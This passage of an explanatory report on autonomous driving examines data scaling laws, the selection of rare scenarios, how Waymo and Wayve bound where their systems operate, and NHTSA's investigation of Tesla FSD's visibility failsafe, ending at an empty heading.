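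How much more data appears to help also depends on the measure. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024) at the robotaxi company Cruise trained models on 2.2 million to 120 million segments of human driving. These models predict the next movement from a map and the tracked positions of road users. Their validation loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the movement that actually followed, fell with an exponent of only 0.102, so halving it would take nearly 900 times as much data. Over the range they tested, the fitted loss fell by about a third, but the shares of planned paths that overlapped with another road user or left the road each fell by 80%. A slowly falling loss can therefore accompany large gains in driving. These gains still shrank as the data grew, and most of them came from the first increase, from 2.2 million to 21 million segments.

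### Why the closed-loop results disagree

All of these figures come from open-loop tests. In closed loop, the studies disagree about whether more data keeps helping.

The most optimistic result comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, which Waymo rounds to 500,000. They then gave some of the models a route to follow in 30-second simulated scenarios. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures kept falling as the amount of training increased.

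Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics compared two kinds of planner on simulated training data in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026).

| Study | Model's main input | Closed-loop test | Result as training grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | Two highway scenarios with little traffic | Distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours, at about 1 km |
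| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and lidar | 100 reconstructed real scenes | Navigation and efficiency improved steadily; gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Tracked road users, map, traffic lights | Simulated scenarios chosen for interest and variety | Failures kept falling |
| Huang and colleagues | Tracked road users, map | Example drives on real roads | No trend measured |
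| Holtz and colleagues | Simulated camera images | 220 short routes | One planner slowed after about 8,000 scenes; the other kept improving |

Performance can plateau partly because errors build up. A small steering mistake puts the car in the kind of position that SimScale adds artificially, and a model can learn little from ordinary recordings about how to recover from it. Naumann and colleagues think this partly explains their result.

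The type of planner probably also matters. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A planner that must produce a single best guess may aim for the middle. A diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible paths, can choose a side. When Holtz and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data, only the single-guess planner's improvement slowed. The planners that plateaued in the two earlier studies had also learned by this kind of averaging. The Waymo model instead samples 128 possible paths and picks one close to most of the others, with some preference for progress.

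This explanation fits all the results, but only the Mercedes-Benz experiment isolates it. Unlike NVIDIA's network, the Waymo study's models receive the output of a perception system, so they avoid the mismatch between real and simulated images that may have held back that network. The Waymo study also increased data, model size and computing power together, so the fall in failures can't be credited to data alone. Under its fitted rule, ten times the computing power goes with a model about 4.3 times as large and only 2.8 times as many training examples. Failures also include cars that are too slow or too fast, so the total could fall without any change in collisions.

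Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared different kinds of model. That doesn't explain the plateaus at NVIDIA and Li Auto, where the researchers kept the basic design and varied the amount of data. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, says that developers can begin to know "with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. However, the technical report says its range of computing power was too small to establish a power law for the driving measures.

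Open-loop error can also stay almost the same when driving performance changes a lot. When Holtz and colleagues compressed the information that reached their planner, the share of test routes it completed rose from 36% to 57%, while its open-loop error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect that the original planner had memorised irrelevant landmarks. To rely on a scaling law, a developer would have to fit it to closed-loop results from its own planner.

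### How a rare condition disappears in the average

Even a perfect closed-loop power law would describe only the average error across test scenes. For example, if 99.9% of scenes are ordinary and 0.1% show a rare condition, such as a flooded road, the error in ordinary scenes could follow the exponent that Zheng's team measured while the error on flooded roads never improves.

| Training data | Error in ordinary scenes | Error on flooded roads | Average error |
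|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1× | 1.00 m | 4.00 m | 1.003 m |
| 40× | 0.50 m | 4.00 m | 0.504 m |
| 1,600× | 0.25 m | 4.00 m | 0.254 m |

A curve fitted to the averages would have an exponent of about 0.187 instead of 0.188, a difference too small to show that the system had learned nothing about floods. If the error on flooded roads doubled to 8 metres while the data grew 40-fold, the average error would still fall by 49%. A test set of 1,300 recordings would contain only one or two flooded roads, and a set of 100 would probably contain none.

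This can happen in trained networks, at least in simplified experiments. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), small networks learned several tasks of unequal value. Error fell almost to zero on the tasks that fitted within a network's capacity, but on the others it stayed near that of a trivial guess, even after ten times the usual amount of training. Driving networks are much larger, but a car's computer still limits their size. The example shows that longer training doesn't always improve performance on the neglected cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a model whose average performance improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically in rare, safety-critical cases.

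There is a theoretical reason to expect slow progress on rare conditions. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats learning as the gradual coverage of patterns, some common and some very rare. If the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^(−α), the exponent of the scaling law is

b = (α − 1) / α

A smaller α means that rare patterns make up more of the total, and b approaches zero as α approaches 1. Zheng's exponent of 0.188 would correspond to an α of about 1.23. With 40 times the data, the model would then cover about 20 times as many patterns, and the remaining error would come entirely from patterns rarer than those. Requiring several examples of each pattern instead of one leaves b unchanged. Under the theory, a scaling law describes how slowly random collection covers rare conditions, though real driving data may not follow this distribution.

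The loss can fall even when the training data adds no new driving conditions. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained more than 200 video-generating models on a fixed collection of driving recordings. Repeating the same recordings reduced the loss much as new ones would have. The resulting curve also predicted the loss of a far larger model to within 3.6%. However, a lower loss doesn't show whether a model was trained again on the same sunny street or for the first time on a snowy one.

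### What a few thousand chosen clips can do

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether it is better to add rare scenarios deliberately. They sorted their demonstrations into 23 types and picked two that the model handled poorly: changing lanes at a side road, and joining a main road or highway from a side road. They then increased the number of demonstrations of these two types while keeping the total amount of training data constant.

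| Scenario | Demonstrations of it | Open-loop error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lane change at a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

About 17,000 extra demonstrations cut the lane-change error by a third. If that error had followed the overall power law, the same improvement would have taken nearly 15 million more demonstrations of ordinary driving, on top of the 2 million in the dataset. This supports using triggers to select clips from a fleet. It also undermines the idea that volume makes labels unnecessary, because the researchers could add these scenarios only after defining them and finding them in the data, using navigation information, perception results and the car's own motion. The published results cover only the two chosen scenario types, so they don't show whether performance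 in others got slightly worse.

The same study has the best evidence that more training data can help with situations the model hasn't seen. The researchers trained the model without two types of scenario, steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did clearly worse on these than on similar scenarios it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on the highway obstacle than on the comparison scenarios.

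The researchers call this combinatorial generalisation. The training data still included driving at high speed and steering around obstacles at low speed, and the model learned to combine them. This helps a coverage argument because no dataset can include every combination. If a developer could show that a model reliably combines familiar elements, the training data might need to cover only single conditions and perhaps pairs. But two open-loop examples are not enough to show this, and some combinations create new hazards, such as black ice, which may surprise a driver who knows wet roads and freezing temperatures only separately.

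Some skills also appear only once the dataset is large enough. Holtz and colleagues trained a model on two sets of simulated routes, one larger than the other but with the same mix of scenarios. The model trained on the smaller set failed to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, while the model trained on the larger set made way by merging into slower traffic. The model trained on the larger set still failed on about 27% of the test routes, and it ran a red light in 19% of those failures. In one case it drove through the light after some pedestrians had finished crossing, as if it had learned to wait for the pedestrians and not for the signal.

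### MOSAIC and the return of domain labels

If different kinds of data help by different amounts, a developer can estimate a separate scaling law for each. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, do this with a method called MOSAIC, presented at the CVPR conference. It works in three stages:

1. Divide the available clips into domains, and rank the clips within each domain by how useful they are likely to be.
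2. Train a few trial models with extra data from one domain at a time, and fit a curve to the improvement.
3. Add clips one by one, always from the domain with the largest expected gain.

The curve for domain i is

gain_i(n) = a_i · (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

where n is the number of clips added, a_i is the most that the domain can ever contribute, and τ_i sets how slowly its benefit runs out. Suppose one city has a = 4 and τ = 500, and another has a = 6 and τ = 3,000. The first clip from the first city is worth about 0.008 points and the first from the second city about 0.002. MOSAIC would take some 690 clips from the first city before it took any from the second, although the second has more to offer in the long run.

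In the main experiment, the domains were Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas. The score, out of 100, combines nine measures such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. A model trained on 1,000 ten-second clips scored 72.0. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4, while adding 4,000 clips chosen by MOSAIC instead raised it to 84.3. MOSAIC could match the random selection's score with 82% fewer added clips. On a second, more carefully curated dataset, it matched the score from training on every available clip while adding 42% fewer clips.

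Choosing the clips the model was least certain about scored 73.5, much worse than choosing at random. Xu and colleagues include uncertainty in their proposed formula for ranking recordings, so a developer should test such a formula before relying on it.

MOSAIC brings domain labels back because they save data and computing power. The labels can take little effort to produce. In another experiment, a vision-language model captioned each clip, and software sorted the captions into six groups, including one for busy crossings with pedestrians and one for rain and overcast skies. An engineer could use the same labels to count clips for each condition in an operational design domain (ODD).

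However, unlike a coverage argument, MOSAIC aims to raise the overall score. A condition that makes up 0.1% of the test scenes can add at most 0.1 points, however badly the car drives in it, so MOSAIC would sensibly select other data. In the four-city experiment, it selected no clips from Las Vegas for most of the process because they were expected to improve the score only slightly, though a safety engineer might still have wanted them.

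A developer could change this by choosing a different target, since Dimlioglu and colleagues allow any way of combining the measures. The developer could set a minimum score for each ODD condition and use MOSAIC to find the least data that reaches every minimum. The method would need some adaptation, because it assumes that gains from different domains add up. The fitted curves would also need more trial runs, because the published city curves rest on two each, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can pass through two points even if its shape is wrong.

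Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with particular streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that scores are inflated when training and test drives overlap geographically. At a wide Boston intersection without lane markings, a model trained on drives through it followed their path and scored 0.90 out of 1. The same type of model, trained on data from separate areas, turned right, drove off the road and scored 0. If extra clips from Pittsburgh mainly teach a model Pittsburgh's streets, they would raise its score less in a new city.

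### Conditions missing from the training data

None of these scaling studies removed a basic condition, such as snow or darkness, from its training data and then measured in closed loop whether more data of other kinds made up for it. The scenarios Zheng's team withheld were new combinations of familiar elements. Experiments on transferring driving models between countries come closer to such a test, but their results conflict.

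*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulated driver trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In one scene from Boston, a car it controlled stayed on the left and hit another head-on. Three of the four cars it controlled in that scene crashed, and none reached its goal. But in *TerraZero* (2026), a driver trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by one whose training had included Singapore. Both were trained by self-play, in which simulated cars learn from driving among one another without human examples. The US-trained driver had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes.

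Whether a model can handle a condition missing from its training data therefore depends on what it has learned, which cannot be determined from an inventory of the data or the number of hours. Both experiments used simulated traffic and maps, so they provide little evidence about conditions that change camera images.

NVIDIA had most of what it needed for a better test of whether more data can make up for missing conditions. Naumann and colleagues recorded the road type, light and surface for their data and kept the mix the same at every dataset size. About 5% of the driving was on snow or ice, or roughly 410 hours in the largest set. They published separate curves for lane keeping, lane changes and turns, but not for these conditions. A developer with such labels could remove the snow and ice, train on increasing amounts of the remaining data, and plot the error on snowy roads. If the curve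 flattened at a high error, more hours on other surfaces could not replace driving in snow. If the error kept falling, including in closed-loop tests, the developer would have a reason to ask for less coverage, but only for that condition and that model.

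## How Waymo and Wayve limit where a broadly trained driver operates

A company with a broadly trained system still has to decide where to let it drive, because it lacks evidence that more data can make up for a condition missing from the training data. Waymo trains one system, the Waymo Driver, for all its cities but opens the service one area at a time. Wayve also trains one model and plans to expand without first mapping each city or programming the car for local habits.

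### How Waymo adds a city

Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). A year earlier, it was starting driverless operation in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow within weeks. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo describes a routine that it uses for every new city:

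1. Compare the system's driving in the city with a proven baseline.
2. Identify local characteristics that set the city apart.
3. Refine the system where these cause difficulty.
4. Validate the changes on real roads and in simulation, then include them in a regular software release.

Waymo planned to run its cars without a human driver in these five cities for some time before opening the service to the public. It reports that each new city requires fewer local refinements.

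The comparison with a baseline makes the training data less important. An assessor needs to know whether the car drives as well in Miami as elsewhere, not whether the training data include Miami. The comparison also works for a system with pretrained parts, but it reveals common differences more easily than rare ones. It might miss a street that floods twice a year, even though an odd local habit at junctions would show up within days.

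Waymo also checks twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the criteria help establish that the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended location and has monitoring that can detect new risks. An internal steering committee and Safety Board then judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set in advance.

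*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the company's tests. Engineers choose concrete scenarios for a given ODD, run the candidate software through each one in simulation, and compare the collision and serious-injury results with acceptance criteria.

### How Waymo adds snow

Waymo's method for a new weather condition is closer to the older coverage argument. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps:

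1. Understand the condition. Waymo separates a light dusting from a whiteout, and snow-covered roads from icy patches. It collected tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan.
2. Adapt the system. The software learns to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and changes its speed and braking when grip is low.
3. Validate it on public roads, closed courses and in simulation. One simulated scene shows New Orleans after a once-in-a-century snowfall.
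4. Expand the service, with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions.

Ordinary driving would supply too little data on snow. Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, said in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and that the rarer ones make up only a fraction of a percent. Waymo has since opened in Denver, which averages about 56 inches of snow a year. Its coldest city until then was Nashville, which gets under five inches, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

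### The approved domain and the daily limits

In California, a manufacturer states its own ODD when it applies to deploy driverless cars. Under rules proposed by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the manufacturer would also have to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that ODD (California DMV, 2025). Some ODD descriptions are much more detailed than others, as the department's list of permits from spring 2025 shows (California DMV, 2025).

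| Company | Area | Hours | Speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in four metropolitan areas, plus two interstates | Daytime | 40 mph | Excludes flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust or fog |
| Nuro | Two counties | All | 25–35 mph | Light rain, light to moderate fog |
| Waymo | Parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles County | All | All | "All rain, fog, and other conditions" |

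The main limit in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is the map. The document includes every type of road, speed limit and hour of the day, and its only other exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. California's DMV approved a larger map in November 2025. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, approved the matching passenger safety plan in August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

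Within this domain, Waymo can restrict its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside the current limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop. Regulators have approved the broader domain, but Waymo can change these narrower limits at any time. The narrower limits govern each trip, but the public mostly learns about them from recalls and service suspensions.

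### What Waymo concludes from 200 million miles

In August 2026, Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, by Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software. Three of the lessons explain why the company adds safeguards to a broadly trained network.

Lidar measures shapes, cameras detect signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. A car with all three is more likely to drive safely when one performs badly, which helps it operate in a wider range of weather.

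Thirumalai also defends detailed maps, which Waymo uses to speed up validation in a new city. The car uses the map as one more input, a kind of memory that helps when visibility is poor. Having the map leaves more computing power for handling changes, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Thirumalai calls the onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws "non-negotiable". The layer is based on AI, so it needs testing in each condition, as NVIDIA's arbiter does. Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car cannot refresh a bad answer.

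Another lesson describes how a vision-language model can help the car understand a police officer's hand signals at a collision. Three months later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they sometimes failed to stay stopped for such signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had already corrected the software. The company's operating record is therefore better evidence of whether its safeguards work than its August list, which explains how they should work.

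### Wayve's single model

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants to make self-driving possible for "any vehicle, any brand, and anywhere around the world". The company has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping them or writing code for local rules, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). TechRound reported that a single model drove in 90 cities during one 90-day tour, on roads from rural lanes to mountain highways. Kendall said the same software had driven in Tokyo, Milan and Montana.

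This is good evidence that the model can adapt to unfamiliar streets, but much weaker evidence that it can drive there alone. If the car covered 100 miles in each of the 90 cities without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious errors would still be one per 3,000 miles overall and three per 100 miles in any single city.

Wayve's commercial services are much more limited than its tests. Uber began offering rides with Wayve's system in London on September 3, 2026, with fewer than 20 cars (Reuters, *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*, 2026). A trained driver with a London private-hire licence oversees every trip (Leggett, *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*, 2026). Wayve's Tokyo pilot with Nissan and Uber is also supervised (The Next Web, *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*).

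Wayve plans to supply its driving system for robotaxis built by Stellantis, and Nissan intends to use the system in its Elgrand people carrier in Japan by March 2028. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, called the system the "most advanced" but told Reuters that it is hard to see how it makes decisions.

A supervising driver provides much of the protection that an ODD boundary otherwise would. The driver can take over in fog, at a flooded junction or in a situation that no one listed, so Wayve can drive in many places without first proving that its model is safe in each. Once Wayve operates without a supervising driver, it will need another way to handle these cases.

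Tesla similarly claims a general solution, supported by Elluswamy's account of a system that drove in China without Chinese training data. But its driverless Cybercab service, which started on the same day as Wayve's in London, began with a small number of cars in one city, Austin, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. Tesla told NHTSA it would add vehicles and locations gradually.

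### How much an event-free record proves

Miles driven without a human in the car are valuable because no supervisor corrects the system's mistakes. How much evidence they provide about a rare condition depends on how many of them were driven in that condition.

If an event happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

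r_max = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

For 200 million miles, this gives a bound of 1.5 events per 100 million miles. If a condition makes up 0.1% of the driving, the cars have covered only 200,000 miles in it, so the bound for that condition is 1,000 times weaker, at 1.5 events per 100,000 miles.

The table compares this with two other totals. The California DMV requires at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD before a company can apply to deploy most types of driverless vehicle, and Waymo now reports 270 million autonomous miles.

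| Miles without the event | Overall upper bound | Miles in a condition that makes up 0.1% | Upper bound in that condition |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 6 per 100,000 miles | 50 | 6 per 100 miles |
| 200 million | 1.5 per 100 million miles | 200,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 miles |
| 270 million | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 270,000 | 1.1 per 100,000 miles |

The extra 70 million miles add little evidence about the rare condition. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover about 200,000 miles a year in that condition, so even after 200 million event-free miles overall, the true rate could be as high as three events a year. That rate may be acceptable for minor damage such as a scraped bumper, but not for hitting a child.

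The formula assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same driver. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, but on only three days. If a type of failure not yet observed also came in groups of about four, the upper bound on individual events would be about four times as high.

It also assumes that the system stays the same. From September 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the problem appeared only after a software release in August changed how the system predicts the behaviour of others. The system then sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way. Millions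 of earlier miles could not have revealed this, because the older software didn't behave this way.

Waymo's record is still strong evidence about its average safety. The company reports 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers in the cities it serves.

### What a boundary adds, and what it costs

With a boundary, an assessor knows what to test. If the claim is that a car drives safely in Phoenix at night, the assessor can list the roads and situations it covers, and a bad result could disprove it. If the claim is that the car drives safely anywhere, the assessor can't tell where to stop testing. A safety record also needs a boundary, because an average over 15 cities applies only to driving with a similar mix of roads and weather.

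Boundaries also help contain failures. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways after seven of its cars entered a Bay Area construction site in one day, but it continued to serve city streets. A company that couldn't separate freeways from other roads would have had to stop service completely or accept the risk.

Engineers define the boundary in human terms, such as snow, night or freeway, which may not match the distinctions the network has learned. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who helped develop the UL 4600 safety standard, has said that partly snow-covered signs and lane markings could be hard for a robotaxi to understand, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*. A sign can stay covered on a sunny day after ploughs have cleared the road. Waymo's California exclusion for widespread snow on the roadway would not apply then, but the car might still miss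 the sign.

Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, made a related objection when he told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes "brittle" in unusual situations. He said human drivers stay safe by acting cautiously when they don't know what will happen next. If a model could reliably do the same, Wayve would not have to list every danger in advance. But the model would have to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and caution would have to be the right response.

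A boundary can also be too narrow. Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable, and Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained on enough data could combine familiar elements in ways it had not seen. If Waymo's system really is much safer than human drivers, each month of unnecessary delay in a new city leaves people travelling with more dangerous drivers. When a company repeats the full set of checks in every similar suburb, the later checks probably add little safety.

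Neither side yet has the evidence to settle which approach is safer. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but would not call either approach safer. Koopman described Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several that might work. He expects safe driverless operation across the United States to take at least another decade and to require further innovation.

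A driving system's wide experience seems a good reason to shorten the checks for a new city, especially if the system has done well in several similar ones. It still needs a defined operating domain, because success in 15 cities doesn't show which unusual conditions it will meet in the sixteenth.

### The flooded road inside Waymo's domain

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

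The car recognised the hazard, so neither an inventory of flood images in the training data nor a test of whether the perception system detects water would have exposed the problem. The car also became more cautious, roughly as Badrinarayanan recommends, but slowing down was not enough. To find the fault, someone would have had to test the driving decision at a flooded road with a higher speed limit.

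A boundary based on places could not prevent this, because a street inside the service area can flood within hours. Waymo's weather description did not help either, because "All rain, fog, and other conditions" appears to include floods. The California statement still had this wording in August, three months after the recall report. Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, had explicitly excluded flooded highways, although its system covered only slow daytime driving on freeways.

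Waymo's first remedy was to narrow what it calls the approved scope of operation. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It could do this quickly because it owns every car and already had a way to adjust their limits.

These controls rely on forecasts instead of actual road conditions, so they may close many roads that stay dry and would miss a flood from a burst water main. They also proved difficult to set. SFist (2026) reported that in May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. Three of these were among the five cities where Waymo had announced driverless operation in November 2025. Waymo, following its routine for new cities, had evidently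 not resolved how the cars should handle floods before they began carrying passengers there.

Construction zones show how hard it is to use a type of road as a proxy for a situation. After the freeway incidents in April and May, Waymo updated the software to recognise these zones better, and began returning to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets.

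The freeway ban is easy to enforce and keeps the cars away from workers in freeway construction zones. But it also rules out many miles of ordinary freeway that the cars may handle well, and it doesn't cover construction zones on city streets.

An ODD that named the situation would have to include a description of the hazard, evidence that the car can detect it, and the action the car must take. For floods, the ODD might require the car to stop before any standing water whose depth the car can't determine. Engineers could test this rule on a closed course with different water depths, speeds and light levels. They could also check it after each software release, which they couldn't do with only a map of the service area.

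## How US and Dutch regulators examined Tesla's supervised driving system

Waymo uses a map to limit where its cars drive without a human. Tesla sets far fewer limits on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, because a driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails. FSD is therefore a driver-assistance system, at Level 2 on the J3016 scale, unlike Tesla's driverless Cybercab service. A Level 2 system also has an operational design domain (ODD), but the driver has to notice when the car has left it. Drivers can realistically do this only if they know the limits or the car warns them in time.

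Two regulators have examined FSD at different stages. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects once the cars are on the road. In the EU, a national authority must approve a system before customers can use it, and for FSD this was the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

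NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after companies reported four FSD crashes in poor visibility. By March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. NHTSA is also examining whether six more crashes are related, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

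The alleged defect concerns the warning to the driver. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

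Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. Tesla had also announced a technique called direct photon-counting, which it said eliminated the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it.

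The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. This is a traceability problem in the crash records, though traceability is usually discussed in relation to training data. If a company can't reliably identify the crashes in which its system was driving, it will have even more trouble identifying those that happened in fog.

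### ODD questions for cars already on the road

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Several concern matters that a developer making a coverage argument would settle before release.

| Question about the operating domain | What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide |
|---|---|
| How well does the system work in each condition? | The distances at which it detects and classifies objects, and its accuracy in measuring relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
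| Where are its limits? | The conditions that reduce its ability to find a path, with measures of severity such as fog density |
| Does it notice when it reaches them? | The conditions it recognises, how long recognition takes, and the conditions it cannot recognise |
| Does it hand over in time? | The time between the alert and disengagement, and any braking or steering in between |

NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe the system's limits separately for each approach to detecting objects that it used between 2020 and 2026. If Tesla has no performance figures for a condition, it must provide comparable test data, or explain what performance it expects and why. A reply without figures for fog would show that Tesla released the system without measuring how far it can detect objects in fog.

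The timing matters because a car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second. Suppose the software needs two seconds to recognise a dust cloud and the driver needs another two to react. The car will have travelled 120 metres before anyone brakes, which may be further than the driver can see.

The request about conditions the system cannot recognise is the hardest to answer. Tesla can list the conditions it has found in tests or crashes, but not those that nobody has discovered, which ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios. The nine crashes are useful because they revealed failures that no one had to anticipate.

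NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The answers would therefore cover only part of FSD's operating domain and include little about, for example, a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road.

### Training data for the failsafe

NHTSA asks about training data only for the software that detects poor visibility. For two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", Tesla must give the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each set. Tesla must also say when it expanded or changed the data, and supply ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe.

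This request is a small version of the older coverage argument. It is feasible because the failsafe has a narrow task, and someone must have decided which examples count as degraded visibility in order to train it. Because the alleged defect concerns the warning, NHTSA makes no such request about the network that drives the car, which learns mainly from human driving. Even a complete reply therefore wouldn't show how much foggy driving the main network had learned from.

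NHTSA also asks how often each version of the failsafe was right and wrong, but it doesn't ask for these counts by condition. A failsafe that misses most dust clouds could still do well overall if few test examples show dust. NHTSA could see from the other figures that dust was rare in the test set, but it would need to ask again to learn how well the failsafe handled dust.

Tesla also has a reason to make the failsafe less sensitive. Suppose visibility is seriously degraded for 0.1% of driving time, or 36 seconds in ten hours. A failsafe that wrongly reports poor visibility 1% of the rest of the time would add about six minutes of false warnings, more than 90% of all warning time, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Tesla could raise the threshold, but the failsafe would then miss more real cases. NHTSA asks for every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections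 and the resulting braking, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

NHTSA also asks Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode and vehicle model. With these figures, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for FSD overall, but not for FSD in poor visibility. That rate would matter because nine crashes in a million miles of dense fog would be alarming, while nine in a billion would suggest that the system handles fog fairly well. Tesla could estimate the miles driven in fog by comparing its cars' locations with weather records. Miles driven in glare would be harder to estimate because glare depends on the direction of the road and the position of the sun.

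### What Tesla told drivers about the limits

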